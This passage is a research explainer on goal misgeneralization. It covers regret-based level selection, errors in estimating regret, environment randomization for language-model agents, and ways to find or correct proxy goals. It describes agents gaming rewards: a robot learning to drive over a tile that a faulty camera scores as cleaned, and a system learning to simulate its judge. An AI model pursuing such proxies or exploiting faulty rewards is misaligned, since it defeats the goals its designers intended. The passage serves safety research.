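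Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary choose the levels with the lowest scores, and it filled its collection with impossible levels, such as mazes where walls cut off the cheese. For most training mixes in the corner game, about 80 percent of its levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. The agents learned little and did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy could do better there, so selecting levels for high regret doesn't favor impossible ones.

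### Replaying and editing levels

No practical program can search every possible mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. *Prioritized replay* works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of levels from the ordinary training mix, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
3. In other rounds, train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

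A method called ACCEL adds a further step, *level editing*. After each round of training, the program makes 12 small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point. It keeps the edited levels whose estimated regret is high, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

Both methods usually trained agents on far more distinguishing levels than the ordinary mix contained. In the corner game, agents trained with either method sought the cheese when only 1 percent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. Level editing with exact knowledge of regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

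When the researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze, some of the agents performed poorly in certain positions. The methods also took about twice as long as ordinary randomization, 80 minutes instead of 40 for the cheese games, because the agent had to play levels that it did not learn from.

When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, neither method could multiply them. The edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese out of the corner or separated it from the dish. A further experiment allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place, and level editing could then prevent the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. This is encouraging, but it worked because the researchers had made the cheese's position something the program could edit.

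### When the adversary misjudges regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible score in a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead estimated regret as the highest score the agent had ever reached in the level minus its current average there. This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. Suppose the best possible score is 3, the agent's highest score is 2, and it now averages 1.9. Its true regret is 1.1, but the estimate is 0.1.

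This was a serious problem in the game with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels contain few chests, so an agent is unlikely to score highly on them by chance, and the adversary did not favour them. Level editing did worse than ordinary randomization in this game, apparently because its greater flexibility let it produce more of the levels that the faulty estimate favoured.

Level editing also worked here when regret was calculated exactly. But exact regret depends on the best possible score in each level, and the researchers found that score by having a program check 21,600 possible sequences of collecting keys and opening chests per level, which nobody could do for a robot in an ordinary home.

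*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate of regret that uses the critic's predictions of future reward and doesn't require the agent to have succeeded at a level often. If the critic predicts 0.8 partway through an attempt and 0.3 later, with no reward in between, the agent has probably missed a chance to earn about 0.5. This estimate led to better performance than the usual ones, especially in large mazes where a few levels required the agent to find a key first.

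Mead and colleagues studied performance and did not test for wrong goals. Their method sets the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved, because an overoptimistic critic may give an impossible level a high score. This rule could cause trouble if designers used the method to prevent wrong goals. An agent that always runs past the coin would never solve some of the levels that could correct it, so the adversary would not select those levels.

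### Language model agents

Researchers have also begun to randomize the environments in which language models learn to act. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, added irrelevant text to a model's observations during reinforcement learning. In a simulated household, for example, the model might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. The goal, the available actions and the reward stayed the same. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of including such text, because too much of it made the tasks hard to learn.

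Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, was trained in one environment and tested in others. ALFWorld is a simulated household, WebShop is an online shop, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The table gives the model's success rates in environments other than the one it had just trained in.

| Trained in | Tested in | Before this training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
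|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4% | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4% | 15.0% | 24.8% |

Ordinary training often made the model much worse at other tasks, and the added text usually reduced this decline. Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment starting from a version of the model that had first learned from demonstrations. Across all 15 comparisons, success was higher with the added text in 11, lower in three and unchanged in one.

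The study measured only success, so when a model fails in the online shop, we can't tell whether it is pursuing a goal left over from the household or has become worse at shopping. The added text was also not designed to separate a particular proxy from the intended goal. The results are evidence that irrelevant variety can help a model keep its abilities, but not that it helps the model learn the right goal.

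In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) more directly compare general variety with variation in the feature that causes the problem. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to choose and call software tools. Some test cases had misleading names or descriptions, and the model's main mistake there was to pick a tool whose name suggested efficiency but whose description listed a higher cost. After ordinary training, the model was right in 18.8 percent of these cases. Training with other kinds of variation, such as typing errors and duplicate tools, raised this to 23.0 percent. Including misleading names and descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 percent.

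Other variety therefore provided a little over a third of the improvement. Training with all these variations also made the model better at recovering from failures such as time-outs, which were absent from its training. The gap between normal accuracy and accuracy after such failures fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, apparently because the model gave up less often. But including a feature in training did not always make the model robust to it. A wrong tool that shared the right tool's name confused the model about as easily as before, although its training included many such cases. The researchers suggest that the model lacked the capacity to tell the two tools apart.

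Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy too, so their results can't show what a model was pursuing when it chose the wrong tool. Developers also have few established ways to judge whether training is varied enough. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have developed several frameworks for checking whether training environments are correct, but have done much less work on measuring their diversity.

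### Features that designers can't vary or don't notice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, but not that designers know the proxy. Creating such a level in a simulator may only require moving an object. It is harder when the feature is a property of the training process itself, such as the fact that it takes place in a simulator, or when the necessary situation is too dangerous or expensive to create.

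They also assume the reward is correct in those levels. Suppose the company counts clean patches with a camera that works only in the lamp's light. If the company then moves some of the dirt into dark corners, the robot earns nothing for cleaning there, and it learns from the randomized training to stay near the lamp.

An adversary could make a faulty reward more harmful. Suppose one room in 10,000 has a shiny tile, which the camera mistakes for a freshly cleaned patch each time the robot crosses it. Ordinary training would rarely expose the robot to this fault. But a robot that seeks dirt would have very high regret in that room under the faulty reward, so the adversary would keep choosing the room until the robot learned to drive back and forth over the tile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the intended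 goal as uncertain in those cases.

When a person or program judges a system's answers, the system may learn to simulate the judge, which is the failure that Friedl and colleagues describe. Varying the questions does not by itself discourage this, because the same judge determines the reward for each new question.

Designers also can't deliberately vary a feature they haven't noticed. In Monster Gridworld, the relevant feature was the length of the training episodes, which is easy to overlook because it is not an object in the game. Similarly, Brown and Young's many tests of their agents varied the colours and shapes of objects, so the tests could have missed a dependence on something else.

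A language model may help find such features. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) described the maze task to GPT-4 Turbo, showed it some of the agent's attempts, and asked how training might fail. In 80 percent of the queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location always went together. This was much easier because the prompt included the aim of making the goal generalize and the maze had few features to consider. Current models are far more capable, but ordinary training environments also contain far more features that could matter.

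### When no reward is available in the new cases

Sometimes designers can observe situations that separate the proxy from the goal but have no reward signal for them. Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed this in the second part of their experiment. They ran a partly trained agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, without training it there. GPT-4 then compared 1,800 pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

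They repeated this with cheese regions of ten different sizes. In fully random mazes, the agent did better than an ordinary agent for seven of the sizes and about as well for the other three. It did not improve when the cheese was always exactly in the corner. The new reward could not help there, and a better language model would not change that, because the agent was still training in mazes where seeking the cheese and seeking the corner were the same thing.

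Another option is to consider several possible rewards. *CoinRun* tests this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the lead author's company. The agent first trained with the coin at the end of every level. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

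One version of the agent, trained on the average of the two rewards, collected the coin in 65.42 percent of the test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. For another version, a person looked at two images, one typical of each hypothesis, and chose the one that showed success. After training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed.

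A single human choice was therefore quite informative once the program had found the right question. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also supplies only the missing reward, so it still needs levels in which the coin has moved. Averaging the rewards is easier in CoinRun than it might be elsewhere, because an agent can often get the coin and then run to the end. If pursuing one possible goal ruled out the other, the average would not determine which to choose.

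An agent might also ask for help after training, when it first meets an unfamiliar situation. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Trinh and colleagues' work on mentors studies agents that detect such situations and can ask an expert for the best action, though asking carries a penalty. This could help when no distinguishing level is available before deployment, but the agent has to detect that something relevant has changed. If the CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suggest, the agent may not detect the change when the coin is in a new place, and it would run on without asking.
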